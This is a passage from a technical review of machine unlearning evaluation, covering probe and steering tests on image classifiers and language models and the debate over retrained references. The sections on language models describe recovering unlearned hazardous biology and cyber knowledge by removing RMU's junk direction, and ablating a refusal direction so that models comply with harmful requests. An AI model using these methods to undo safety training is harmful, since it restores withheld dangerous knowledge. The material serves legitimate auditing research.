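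In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the researchers unlearned half the airplanes. Plain fine-tuning on retained data and CF-k gave average ratios above 1, much like the original model, as expected since both still labelled every forgotten image correctly without added image noise. Other models looked right on the clean images. One came from Noisy Gradient Descent, which fine-tunes on retained data and adds random noise to each update. It misclassified 10.7% of the forgotten images, close to the reference's 9.5%. With hard-to-see image noise of about 0.03 on pixel values between 0 and 1, 7% of the forgotten images had a ratio above 1. With slightly weaker noise, 9% did.

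Those percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. On average, the same model did far worse than the reference on noisy forgotten images, getting 91% of them wrong at the strongest noise, compared with 27% for the reference. Any two networks make different mistakes, so even the worse one should do better on a few images. The experiment did not include a second retrained network, with a different random seed, as a control. If 7% of the images also had a ratio above 1 when this network replaced the unlearned model, the result would not be evidence about forgetting.

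Another problem is that Hsu and colleagues report no images with a ratio above 1 at zero noise, although the unlearned model must have been right and the reference wrong on at least 4.8% of clean images. The two models disagreed on 18.4% of clean images, but the unlearned model was wrong on only 13.6%. When the reference is wrong at zero noise, the ratio divides by zero, which probably explains why these images don't appear in the count. Some of the rise from 0% to 9% may then come from images that are counted only when noise lets the reference get an occasional copy right.

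The strongest case comes from a smaller dataset of 200 training images from each of five CIFAR-10 classes. Hsu and colleagues tested Golatkar and colleagues' NTK method, which approximates the network's training with a linear model. At the strongest noise, 48% of the 100 forgotten images had a ratio above 1. This time the unlearned model was also better on average, with an error rate of 21%, compared with 31% for the reference.

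But the researchers had first trained these networks on all of CIFAR-10, which contains the forgotten images, so the reference had very likely learned from them too. They also fine-tuned the reference for 100 epochs and the original model for 25, which could affect how well each tolerates noise. Adding the same noise to airplanes that neither network had trained on would help separate the explanations. If the unlearned model is better on those as well, it is simply less sensitive to noise.

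Hsu and colleagues also prove that nearby disagreements between an unlearned and a retrained model are hard to avoid. The proof uses the fact that in a space with many dimensions, almost every point on a sphere is close to any region that covers half of the sphere. An image with thousands of pixels is a point in such a space, so if two models disagree on half of all possible inputs, almost any image is a small step from one on which they disagree. The proof assumes that disagreement is this widespread, and nearly all possible inputs are meaningless patterns of pixels on which two networks could easily differ. It also includes every kind of disagreement, even those where the retrained model is right and the unlearned one is wrong. So even where the assumption holds, the theorem doesn't imply that the unlearned model retains information about the forgotten image.

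## Recovery by steering internal features

A forgotten class can also be recovered without changing the weights. Steering changes a model's activations at one layer while it runs, and the remaining layers compute the output from the changed values. Jang and colleagues used steering on image classifiers to test whether unlearning had suppressed a class or deleted it, and other researchers have used it to recover forgotten facts from language models. In the image experiments, however, the steering signal came from the original model, which had not undergone unlearning.

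### The restoration test

Jang and colleagues used a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21K. This transformer cuts an image into patches and passes them through twelve layers, with 768 activations per patch at each layer. They fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 or Imagenette and then unlearned one class, which was birds in CIFAR-10 and gas pumps in Imagenette.

For each layer they tested, they trained a sparse autoencoder. Its encoder rewrites the activations as a list of features and sets all but the K largest to zero, and its decoder turns the list back into activations. K was 16 for CIFAR-10 and 32 for Imagenette. The test then has five steps:

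1. Record which features are active on which images, and discard any that are always or never active.
2. Score how well each feature picks out the forget class.
3. Keep the 5K/4 best features, which makes 20 for CIFAR-10 and 40 for Imagenette. Jang and colleagues call these expert features.
4. Match the unlearned model's features to the original's with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best one-to-one pairing between two lists. (It always finds a partner, even for a feature that unlearning has destroyed.)
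5. Run the same image through both models, push the unlearned model's expert features toward the original's values, decode the result and let the unlearned model's remaining layers produce an answer.

The score in the second step is the F1 score, which combines precision $P$, the share of a feature's active cases that belong to the class, with recall $R$, the share of the class on which the feature is active:

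$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If a feature is active on 90% of the birds, and 75% of the cases where it is active are birds, its F1 score is 0.82.

As a check, the researchers set the expert features to zero. Depending on the layer, accuracy fell by 95 to 99 points on birds and by 83 to 99 on gas pumps, while accuracy on the other classes changed by about half a point at most. The model needs these features to name the class, but they may not hold everything it has learned about the class. In *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, suppressing a single feature stopped the language model Gemma 3 from writing French but left its understanding of French intact.

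### Ten times the difference

The fifth step gives each expert feature the new value

$$(1-\alpha)\,v_{\text{unl}} + \alpha\,v_{\text{orig}},$$

where $v_{\text{unl}}$ is its value in the unlearned model and $v_{\text{orig}}$ its value in the original. At $\alpha = 1$ the feature gets exactly its original value. Jang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10 to amplify the features, which makes the new value $10\,v_{\text{orig}} - 9\,v_{\text{unl}}$. Suppose a feature has the value 2 in the original model for some photograph of a bird:

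| Value in the unlearned model | Steered value, α = 1 | Steered value, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (erased) | 2 | 20 |
| 0.5 (weakened) | 2 | 15.5 |
| 2 (unchanged) | 2 | 2 |
| 3 (strengthened) | 2 | −7 |

The test intervenes most on the features that unlearning weakened most. It restores an erased feature at ten times its original strength and leaves an intact feature unchanged. The code released by Jang and colleagues also supports multipliers of 1 and 5, but the paper gives results only for 10.

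### Results

The table shows accuracy on the forget class for eight of the twelve methods. Before steering, all eight models had less than 1% accuracy on gas pumps.

| Model | Birds before | Birds, layer 8 | Birds, layer 9 | Birds, layer 10 | Gas pumps, layer 8 | Gas pumps, layer 9 | Gas pumps, layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.0% | 95.7% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 43.4% | 84.8% | 99.0% |
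| Random Label | 0.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4.3% | 82.8% | 99.8% |
| SCRUB | 6.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 95.9% |
| L1-sparse | 0.0% | 97.6% | 99.1% | 99.4% | 84.7% | 91.2% | 96.9% |
| SalUn | 0.0% | 63.3% | 72.8% | 96.3% | 33.2% | 97.1% | 100% |
| Bad Teacher | 9.5% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 7.4% | 1.2% |
| CF-k | 12.2% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 27.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| EU-k | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

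Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods only suppress the class and that retraining from a pretrained checkpoint doesn't delete it either, but that EU-k does delete it.

SCRUB's 100% looks like overwhelming evidence of suppression. But steering raised SCRUB's accuracy on birds by 94 points and the retrained reference's by 96 to 100, so the excess recovery is slightly negative. (The reference isn't a clean comparison, since its pretraining data included birds.)

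Restoring the gas pump class worked best at layer 10, and the researchers take this to mean that more complex datasets store class information deeper in the network. Layer 10 may also work best because a signal inserted there passes through fewer layers before the output, leaving fewer places where unlearning could disturb it. SCRUB's jump from 0.5% to 95.9% between layers 9 and 10 fits either explanation.

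### Finding the class or inserting it

If an unlearning method left the first nine layers unable to detect birds at all and didn't change the later ones, no layer would recognize a bird in a photograph. This is deletion by Jang and colleagues' definition. The restoration test would copy the original model's bird features into layer 9, amplify them tenfold and pass them to later layers that still convert such features into the answer "bird". Accuracy would rise, and researchers using the test would conclude that the method had only suppressed the class.

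A high score shows that the layers after the steered one still respond to the original model's bird features. In some cases that response is a real remnant of the class, but it isn't evidence that the unlearned model still produces those features itself. Steering this way also isn't much of a threat, because anyone who can run the original model on a photograph can read its answer directly.

The experiment doesn't show what the same steering does to other classes. According to the released code's documentation, the test steers only images of the forget class. The accuracies in the table would look the same if steering made the model label every image "bird", which is the problem Samanta and colleagues found with the absolute value. Choosing which images to steer also relies on the true label, since only images of birds are steered.

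Steering the ships and frogs in the same way would be an improvement but might not be conclusive. The original model's bird features should be mostly inactive on a photograph of a ship, so there would be little to insert, and the unlearned model would probably still answer "ship". That result would depend on the original model recognizing that the photograph doesn't show a bird. A more informative test would insert the feature values from a photograph of a bird while the unlearned model processes a ship. If the answer changes to "bird", the inserted values are enough to determine it, and the 100% result for real birds is not evidence of what the unlearned model itself found in those pictures.

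The retrained reference gives another reason to suspect this. It started from the pretrained network and was trained only on the nine remaining classes, so its head was never trained on an image labelled "bird". Pretraining could have given it bird features, but could not have linked them to the third of its ten outputs, which stands for "bird". Yet with steering, it classified up to 99.6% of the birds as "bird". A likely explanation is the "none of the above" effect from the source-free audit. The tenfold push moves the activations away from all nine classes that the head has learned, which leaves only the unused output. One could test this by amplifying 20 unrelated features by the same amount. If the network still predicts "bird", the bird features contributed little to the original result.

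### Why EU-k's zero doesn't show deletion

In the design by Goel and colleagues, EU-k leaves all but the last k layers frozen. The paper by Jang and colleagues doesn't state k. If k was small enough for layers 8 to 10 to stay frozen, the original and unlearned models have identical activations there, and the formula becomes

$$10\,v_{\text{unl}} - 9\,v_{\text{unl}} = v_{\text{unl}}.$$

The steering then has no effect, and accuracy stays at 0% regardless of what the network has retained. These layers would still encode birds exactly as well as the original model does, so the information would not have been deleted.

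A 0% result would be no more informative with a larger k. If EU-k reset the steered layer, it also reset every later layer and trained them all on data without the forget class. Those layers were never trained to use the original model's bird features, so inserting those features should have little effect. A 0% result would then show only that the new layers can't use the old features. A linear probe could directly measure whether the network's own features still separate birds from ships.

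Steering at layer 8 lowered accuracy on birds from 12.2% to 0.1% for CF-k, which fine-tunes the last k layers. The fine-tuned layers may have included layer 8. Alternatively, layer 8 may have been frozen, and accuracy fell because the autoencoder never reproduces activations perfectly. In that case, autoencoder error could also partly explain some of the other low scores, including Bad Teacher's. Comparing layer 8 activations before and after CF-k would distinguish between the two explanations.

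The crude model described earlier hides a class by subtracting a huge number from the class's bias. Its features are identical to the original model's at every layer, so steering them does nothing and the restored accuracy is 0%. This result would suggest that the class had been deleted, even though it was clearly only suppressed.

### Steering language models

In language models, researchers have built steering signals that don't copy the answer from the original. Seyitoğlu, Kuvshinov and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering*, built theirs from the unlearned model alone. They took a question about the forgotten subject, such as who Harry Potter's best friend is, and wrote several anonymized versions in which an ordinary name replaces the telling one. At a given layer, the steering vector $s$ is the difference between the model's activations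 $A$ on the real question $Q$ and its average activations on the anonymized ones, $Q_1$ to $Q_N$:

$$s = A(Q) - \frac{A(Q_1) + \dots + A(Q_N)}{N}$$

Most of what the questions have in common cancels out, and the remaining vector should point toward the forgotten subject. The researchers doubled this vector and added it just before the last layer, only while the model was generating the first token (a word or piece of a word) of its answer.

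The first attack targeted a version of Llama 2 trained to forget everything about Harry Potter. For each of 62 questions, the researchers sampled 2,000 answers and scored each by how often its most common word appeared across the whole sample. If the model still tends toward the correct answer, correct answers should score higher than wrong ones. The AUROC for separating correct from wrong answers was 0.98 for the original model, 0.75 for the unlearned model and 0.92 for the unlearned model with steering. An attacker who picks the most frequent answer would therefore do much better with steering than without it.

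The same attack failed on narrower knowledge. One test used TOFU, a benchmark of question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. For almost all of the 40 questions, the correct answer stayed as rare as before or became rarer with steering. Another test used ROME, a method that overwrites single facts, such as a person's mother tongue. Steering made the false replacement less likely but didn't bring back the true answer.

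Seyitoğlu and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how broadly the model knew each subject. A model can connect Harry Potter to his best friend in many ways, through their school, their adventures and the many articles about them, and steering toward the subject would restore some of these connections. By contrast, it learned an invented author's birthplace from a sentence or two. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments also differed in the unlearning method and the model, and the two failures came from much smaller models than Llama 2.

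In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) reran the attack on three newer or similar-sized chat models, using five unlearning methods and three broad subjects (Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare). Only gradient ascent, the language-model name for Negative Gradient, consistently brought the attack's results close to chance on all three models.

Peleg and colleagues measured whether the difference vectors for many questions about one subject point the same way. In ten language models, the vectors for Harry Potter agreed closely, while those for the invented authors in TOFU scattered. After gradient ascent on Llama 3, the vectors agreed almost as well as before, although the model's answers no longer overlapped with the correct ones at all. The researchers take this as a sign that the knowledge is still there, but the measure doesn't distinguish remembering facts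 about a person from only recognizing a famous name. Across about 45 unlearned models, steering also worked better where the vectors were more scattered (correlation 0.48), the opposite of what one would expect.

### Narrow facts after all

Narrow facts turned out to be within reach of a different vector. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned two models on the TOFU authors and then made them forget 1% of the authors. To build the vector, they went back to the fine-tuned model and made a second unlearned copy that had forgotten *different* authors. The average difference between this copy and the fine-tuned model, on questions about those other authors, gives a direction $g^{(l)}$ for each layer. It should capture what unlearning does to the activations in general. They then subtracted it from the activations $h^{(l)}$ of the model under test:

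$$h^{(l)} \leftarrow h^{(l)} - \alpha\,\|h^{(l)}\|\,g^{(l)}$$

Since $g^{(l)}$ has length 1, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 moves the activations by half their length. The researchers applied this shift at three consecutive layers.

Steering recovered about 50% of the forgotten knowledge in Qwen2.5-7B and 90% in Gemma 2 9B. Random vectors of the same strength recovered much less. A direction computed from English questions also brought back some answers in Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. These are worst-case figures, because Xiang and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and the number of layers using the forgotten questions.

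Building the vector requires the fine-tuned model, which still has all the answers, so this method is more useful as an audit than as an attack. It is a much more convincing audit than the restoration test because the same vector is used for every question and is built from questions about other people. Such a vector can hardly contain a forgotten author's birthplace, so the answers must have come from the unlearned model's weights.

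Removing a direction can be informative too. Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, studied RMU, a method for removing dangerous knowledge. RMU picks a random direction $u$ and trains the model so that, at one chosen layer, its activations $a'$ on hazardous text move toward a large multiple of it, $c \cdot u$. On harmless text, training keeps them close to the original activations $a$. The two parts of the loss are

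$$\|a' - c\cdot u\|^2 \quad \text{and} \quad \|a' - a\|^2.$$

In effect, RMU floods the network with junk whenever a hazardous topic comes up, and the model answers in gibberish. Arditi and Chughtai estimated the junk direction $\hat u$ from the average difference between the two models on hazardous prompts, and then removed it from the activations throughout the network:

$$h \leftarrow h - (\hat u \cdot h)\,\hat u$$

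This closed about 71% of the gap to the original model on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and 45% on cybersecurity. Removing one direction per topic can't add the answers to hundreds of questions, so the recovery is good evidence that RMU had hidden much of the knowledge.

The repair closed only part of the gap. When asked for a mutation that makes flu viruses resistant to a certain drug, the original model named one and the RMU model produced blank lines. The repaired model produced a fluent sentence stating that no such mutation was known. Arditi and Chughtai suspect that RMU had repurposed some of the neurons that used to supply such facts, but their preliminary tests were inconclusive.

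### Is the forgetting only refusal?

An unlearned model might only be refusing to discuss the forgotten subject, just as chat models learn to refuse harmful requests. This is plausible for Xiang and colleagues' main method, which trains the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the forgotten authors. However, they saw the same pattern of recovery after gradient ascent and a related method, neither of which trains the model to give that answer.

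In many chat models, refusal depends largely on a single direction in the activations. This direction is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Removing it makes the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. This allows a direct test of whether unlearning only taught the model to refuse. If it did, removing the direction should also bring back the forgotten answers.

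An experiment on six versions of Llama 3 8B that had unlearned hazardous biology found a clean refusal direction in only one, a variant of RMU. Several of the others produced too much nonsense for refusal to be meaningful, and one no longer refused most harmful requests. In the RMU variant, removing the refusal direction cut refusals from 98% to 0% but did not improve the biology score. Removing the junk direction from the same model closed 61% of the gap. Forgetting and refusal were therefore separate mechanisms in this model, but a single model is weak evidence about others.

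The same experiment is also a reason for caution about multiple-choice scores. In a small sample of questions that the RMU variant got right only after the junk direction was removed, its written explanation supported the correct answer 47% of the time, compared with 60% for questions it had answered correctly all along.

Other methods do work much like a refusal. *Red Teaming LLM Unlearning* describes one that makes a model forget by redirecting its activations toward "I don't know" answers. Undoing the redirection brought back many of the forgotten answers.

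### Controls for a steering test

An attack can carry more information than it seems to. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, made this calculation for an attack that puts an optimized string of 100 tokens in front of each question. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the string can hold about

$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}.$$

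The attack reached nearly 55% accuracy on about 1,300 four-option questions. Storing that many answers takes about $1{,}300 \times 0.55 \times 2 = 1{,}430$ bits, so the string could in principle contain every answer the attack got right. Feng and colleagues don't show that it did, but they recommend that evaluations inject as little information as possible.

The restoration test does poorly by that standard, because naming one class out of ten takes 3.3 bits and the test can insert 20 numbers for every patch of the image, taken from a model that recognizes the class. A steering signal should come from the unlearned model itself, as in the Harry Potter attack, or from unrelated facts, as in the TOFU experiment.

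A test that copies features from the original model needs several extra runs. With $\alpha = 0$, the activations pass through the autoencoder without steering, which shows how much the autoencoder alone changes accuracy. With $\alpha = 1$, no feature goes beyond its original value. Researchers should also report the distance between the two models' activations at the steered layer, since a distance of zero makes the result meaningless. Steering with random features of the same strength, and inserting bird features into the activations for pictures of ships, would show whether the answer depends on the image. Researchers should report accuracy on the retained classes for every run.

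It is just as important to compare against a model that never learned the forgotten material. For invented authors, the language model before fine-tuning is an easy choice, because it had never read about them. If the same steering also gets correct answers from that model, those answers come from lucky guesses or hints in the questions. For an image class, the comparison needs the same kind of matched reference as the prototype attack.

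Trying the test on models whose condition is already known would also help. It should restore the class in a network deliberately made to suppress it, and fail in a network that never learned it. A test that does the reverse can't tell suppression from deletion when the answer is unknown.

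## Whether a retrained model is the right standard

Most of the comparisons so far treat a network that never trained on the forgotten class as the standard for successful forgetting. Cai and colleagues reject this standard because anyone with labelled pictures can usually use such a network's features to recognize the missing class. Defenders of retraining reply that unlearning was never meant to prevent this kind of recognition.

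### The missing class in retrained features

Cai and colleagues retrained networks in 66 settings that varied in dataset, network and number of forgotten classes. The datasets included small photographs, traffic signs and three-dimensional shapes. In each setting they froze the feature extractor and trained a linear probe on its features, using correct labels for every class, including the forgotten ones. *ESC* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) had introduced this test as the Knowledge Retention score.

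With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the probe recognized 75.5% of the test images from the forgotten classes, compared with 4.6% when it used the features of a randomly initialized network. Random features are therefore not enough, and the network must have learned the useful ones from the other classes. A network that separates leopards, wolves and foxes already has features for spots, snouts and ears, and the probe only has to find the combination that identifies a tiger. Gao and colleagues give the same explanation, and point out that this ability to transfer to new classes is usually considered one of the main advantages of neural networks.

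Recovery was higher where the original network was more accurate on the retained classes. Part of that correlation could come from the datasets, since easy images raise both recovery and accuracy. But recovery also rose on a single dataset, as a network became more accurate on the retained classes during retraining.

Gao and colleagues ran the same kind of probe on networks retrained from scratch. The table shows its accuracy on forgotten classes:

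| Dataset and number of forgotten classes | Original network | Retrained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 class | 94.0% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 3 classes | 94.0% | 67.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 1 class | 75.0% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 classes | 75.9% | 60.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 class | 60.8% | 46.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 20 classes | 66.1% | 30.4% |

Retraining usually lowers recovery, and the drop is larger when more classes are left out of the training data. The ten CIFAR-100 classes formed two groups of related classes, so for each class, the retrained network had also been trained without the classes most closely related to it.

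The third row is strange because the probe recognized the class *better* in a network that had never been trained on it. A likely reason is that a trained network packs its own training images into tight clusters, while new images of the same classes scatter more widely. In the retrained network, the forgotten class's training images are also new and scatter as its test images do, so the probe learns a wide region for that class and a narrow one for each other class. Some retained test images should then fall into the wide region. On CIFAR-10 with one forgotten class, accuracy on retained test images was indeed only 90.5% with the probe, compared with 94.7% with the network's own head. Probe accuracy on the forgotten class alone may therefore overstate what a retrained network's features contain. Training the probe on retained images that the network hadn't trained on would correct for this.

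### Three different references

Some "retrained" networks start from random weights, and others start from a pretrained checkpoint that may already have learned the forgotten class. An untrained network with random weights is useful mainly as a lower bound.

Lee and colleagues used two kinds of reference model. For CIFAR-10, they trained the reference from scratch, and the probe correctly classified 44.4% of the forgotten class's test images. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, which they acknowledge isn't strictly retraining from scratch. TinyImageNet's images come from ImageNet, so the pretrained network had almost certainly been trained on the forgotten classes.

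The clearest problem case for this standard is a frozen backbone, a pretrained feature extractor whose weights stay fixed. Cai and colleagues put a new head on a frozen face-recognition network to identify 100 people, then retrained only the head, leaving out one person. A probe recognized 98.9% of that person's photographs both before and after retraining, because the features were identical.

Across 21 settings, the paper's probe recovered an average of 80.1% from the original networks and 78.4% from the retrained ones, a difference of 1.7 points. This average understates the effect of retraining because 12 of the settings have frozen backbones, where the difference is zero by construction. In the other nine, retraining must have lowered recovery by about four points on average, which is still a small effect but more than twice the overall difference.

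If the backbone isn't frozen, fine-tuning can wear away some of what it knew. In the TinyImageNet experiment by Lee and colleagues, the probe recognized 90.5% of the forgotten classes' test images in the original network and 63.3% in the reference, although both started from the same checkpoint. (The paper prints identical output accuracies for this reference and the CIFAR-10 one, which looks like a copying mistake, so the numbers need some caution.)

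The choice of reference can reverse the verdict on a single unlearned model. After Gao and colleagues used SalUn to remove ten classes from a CIFAR-100 network, a probe still recognized 72.7% of their images:

| Reference | Probe accuracy on forgotten classes | SalUn's excess recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly initialized network | 4.6% | +68 points |
| Retrained from scratch | 60.9% | +12 points |
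| Frozen backbone that had learned the classes | 75.9% | −3 points |

The first figure comes from Cai and colleagues, who used the same type of network but chose their own classes to forget. The last is what a reference would score if it kept the original features and replaced only the head. SalUn seems to have removed almost nothing by the first comparison, left a moderate excess by the second, and passed the third. Even when the reference is retrained from scratch, the result depends on the task. When SalUn removed only one class, its probe accuracy was 77.8%, seven points below the reference.

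Of the three baselines, only a model retrained from scratch can show what the forgotten pictures contributed. A random network lacks what the unlearned model learned from other classes, so comparing the two can't separate that knowledge from what remains of the forgotten class. Comparing against a checkpoint that already knew the class hides the remaining knowledge that the test should find.

### What earlier feature tests compare

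Lee and colleagues designed their probe test so that the ideal accuracy on the forgotten class is zero, whatever a retrained network would score. They still use the retrained model as the standard for membership inference, because it didn't train on the forgotten images.

Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, used scratch retraining as the standard for features as well. They removed 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes from a ResNet-50 and compared the results with a network retrained on the other 900. One of their measures, centred kernel alignment (CKA), is high when two networks arrange the same images in similar ways. The other, $A^k$, is the accuracy of a classifier that labels each image by a vote among its five nearest neighbours in feature space. They compute both on separate datasets, such as one of bird species, and combine them into

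$$\text{AGR} = \bigl(1 - |A^k_{\text{unlearned}} - A^k_{\text{retrained}}|\bigr) \times \text{CKA}(\text{unlearned}, \text{retrained}).$$

If the two networks classify 70% and 75% of the birds correctly and their CKA is 0.8, the score is $0.95 \times 0.8 = 0.76$. Because the formula takes the absolute difference in accuracy, a model is penalized equally for falling five points below the reference and for exceeding it by five. In the test by Lee and colleagues, by contrast, lower recovery of the forgotten class is always better.

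Every unlearned model that Kim and colleagues tested was more similar to the original than to the retrained network. This is weaker evidence of retained knowledge than it seems, because an unlearned model starts from the original's weights while a retrained one starts from new random weights, and that alone makes their features differ. Comparing the original with a second network trained on all 1,000 classes from new random weights would show how much of the gap is unrelated to forgetting. The models unlearned with SalUn, Random Label and gradient ascent resembled neither network, and their features had partly collapsed.

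### Unrecognizable and undetectable

Instead of comparing with a reference, Cai and colleagues apply the two limits introduced earlier, which also have exact definitions. Let $\tilde z$ be the released feature vector of an image, $y$ its true class and $C_f$ the set of forgotten classes. A probe $\varphi$ trains on released features with correct labels. The forgotten classes are *unrecognizable* to a family of probes if every probe in it satisfies

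$$\Pr[\varphi(\tilde z) = y \mid y \in C_f] \le \gamma$$

on new images, where $\gamma$ is a small tolerance. For the second limit, a detector trains on the same features but learns only to separate forgotten classes from retained ones. The classes are *undetectable* to a family of detectors if every one of them satisfies

$$|\text{AUC} - \tfrac{1}{2}| \le \gamma.$$

AUC is the same measure as AUROC, so a value of 0.5 means the detector does no better than chance. Purely random features would meet or nearly meet both limits, so Cai and colleagues also require the features to stay useful for the retained classes and for new tasks.

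Both definitions depend on the family of classifiers used. Cai and colleagues tested LEACE, which edits features so that a linear classifier can't use a chosen concept. After the edit, a linear probe recovered 22.8% of the forgotten classes, but a small neural network recovered 71.0%. Retrained networks clearly meet neither limit. Detectors with two hidden layers reached an average AUC of 95.7% on their features, only slightly below the 96.5% reached on the original networks' features.

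### The recovery bound

A theorem in the same paper shows what would make a class unrecognizable. Suppose the network's head now labels each forgotten image of class $c$ as some retained class $k$, its target. Let $Q_{ck}$ be the distribution of features for images of class $c$ with target $k$, $P_k$ the distribution for real images of class $k$, and $\pi_{ck}$ the share of class $c$ that gets this target. If all classes are equally common and $\pi_{ck}$ is below 1, the most accurate possible classifier $\varphi^\star$ satisfies

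$$Q_{ck}(\varphi^\star = c) \le \frac{\text{KL}(Q_{ck} \,\|\, P_k)}{\pi_{ck} - 1 - \log \pi_{ck}}.$$

The left side is the share of these images that the classifier recognizes as $c$. The numerator on the right measures the difference between the feature distributions of these images and real class-$k$ images, and is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The more closely forgotten cats resemble real dogs in feature space, the fewer of them any classifier can recognize as cats without losing accuracy overall.

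The bound holds because the best classifier predicts "cat" only where cats are at least as common as dogs. If a share $r$ of the cats with target "dog" lies in that region, at most a share $\pi_{ck} r$ of the real dogs does too. Two distributions that differ this much in one region have a divergence of at least $r(\pi_{ck} - 1 - \log \pi_{ck})$, and dividing by the factor in parentheses gives the bound.

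The bound is tighter when the forgotten class is spread over more retained classes. If the divergence is 0.36 and the class is spread evenly over 99 retained classes, the denominator is about 3.6 and at most 10% of the forgotten class's images are recognizable. With nine retained classes, the denominator is about 1.3 and the limit rises to 28%. With two, the limit exceeds 100%, so the bound is uninformative.

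But someone searching for one person may not care about overall accuracy. They can accept many false alarms and flag every face that looks even slightly like a match, and the recovery bound doesn't prevent this. Cai and colleagues address this case with a second bound, which applies to detectors. It uses the same divergence but doesn't improve when the class is spread more thinly, and it guarantees chance performance only if the forgotten features follow the target's distribution exactly.

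Retraining does not push a network to meet these conditions. The retrained network may label every cat "dog", but nothing in its training makes cats and dogs overlap in feature space.

### The case for retraining

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that "machine unlearning" should mean only the removal of what a specified set of training data contributed. Training is random, so they compare distributions over many possible training runs. If $\Theta'$ is the unlearned model, $\Theta_R$ a model retrained without the forget set and $\mathcal{L}$ the distribution of each, unlearning succeeds when

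$$\text{Dist}(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'), \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)) \le \tau$$

for some chosen measure of distance and tolerance $\tau$. Researchers can measure the distance between weights or between behaviours, but the reference is always retraining. A retrained language model may still answer some questions about the removed text sensibly, so an unlearned one that refuses them all has moved away from the reference.

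This standard can be stricter than a test on the forgotten questions. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained on mathematical reasoning examples that the developer had no right to use. After unlearning, the model can't answer the questions in that dataset, but it still solves other kinds of hard problems. If a model retrained without the examples couldn't solve those problems, the unlearning has failed by this standard.

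Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, make the idea of influence precise with a memorization score from earlier work. For a training image $x$ with label $y$,

$$\text{mem}(x) = \Pr[f_{\text{with } x}(x) = y] - \Pr[f_{\text{without } x}(x) = y],$$

where the first model trained on $x$ and the second didn't. A cat mislabelled "chair" scores close to 1, because only a model that trained on that picture would call it a chair. An ordinary cat scores close to 0. Retraining removes the difference between the two terms and leaves the rest, which the model owes to other data.

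The same subtraction can be applied to a whole class. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Gao and colleagues, a probe recognized 94% of the class with the original features and 77% with the retrained ones. A defender of retraining would say that the class's own pictures account for those 17 points and that an unlearning method needs to remove only that much. On CIFAR-100, however, the subtraction gives −10 points for one class, so the estimate is only as reliable as the probe.

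Triantafillou and colleagues think people use "unlearning" for two goals. Removing only the given examples they call *untraining*. They reserve *unlearning* for removing the whole behaviour that those examples represent, and there the reference is a model trained without any example of it. If a company finds 50 poisoned images out of 500, retraining without the 50 achieves the first goal but not the second. (Yoon and colleagues want to keep the word "unlearning" for exactly what this paper calls untraining.)

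The distinction doesn't settle the dispute about classes. When the forget set contains every picture of a class, both goals have the same reference model, and a probe can still recognize the class from that model's features. Cai and colleagues want something that neither definition covers, closest to what Triantafillou and colleagues call concept erasure. Concept erasure can guarantee that no classifier of a chosen kind will detect the concept.

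### The case against

The choice of standard affects what a company should promise, although much of the debate is about words. Lee and colleagues take the perspective of the person who requests unlearning. If the model can still use the forgotten knowledge, that person sees no difference and has no reason to care whether the ability came from their own photographs or other people's. Cai and colleagues give two cases where a service must stop releasing features that reveal a class: when a person objects to being identified, and when the service's own policy prohibits a category. In either case, the service cannot justify releasing those features by showing that a retrained network would also reveal the class.

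Lee and colleagues also cite earlier objections to using retrained models as the standard. Different datasets can produce similar weights, which counts against comparing weights, and retrained models vary with the training settings, which counts against relying on a single reference. Researchers can address both objections by training several reference models and comparing their behaviour with that of the unlearned model. The variation does matter in practice, however, as the large differences between retrained networks in the prototype attack show.

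A stronger reply to the critics is that deleting a person from one company's features protects them only from that company's service. The attacker already has labelled photographs and could run them through any other good face-recognition network, including one that has never processed a picture of that person. Deletion may therefore do little for someone who is worried about being recognized at all. It helps more if the service has better features than any other, or if the law makes the company responsible for what its own system reveals.

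### Forgetting more than the reference

Some unlearning methods already make a forgotten class much harder to recover than it is from a retrained network, which may seem safest if retrained networks are too easy to recover from. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Gao and colleagues, a probe recovered 67.1% of one forgotten class after Negative Gradient with extra training on retained data, ten points less than from the retrained network. But accuracy on the retained classes was also about two points lower than the retrained network's.

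For a dangerous category this is an improvement, but for a person it can reveal the deletion. The face-recognition experiment by Ha and colleagues showed that five photographs can be enough to recognize most other pictures of someone the network has never trained on. Suppose a customer tries this with twenty strangers and it fails for only one. The customer can reasonably guess that this person asked for deletion, and doesn't need a retrained model to do so, because the other nineteen strangers serve as the reference.

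Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's attack through similar classes exploits the same kind of gap in the outputs. The remedy in the same dissertation is to train toward the probabilities that a retrained network would give. On CIFAR-10, this made the gap to retrained models under that attack 46% smaller than with the best earlier method. Retraining is therefore a sensible target for hiding that a deletion took place, even though it leaves the class recognizable.

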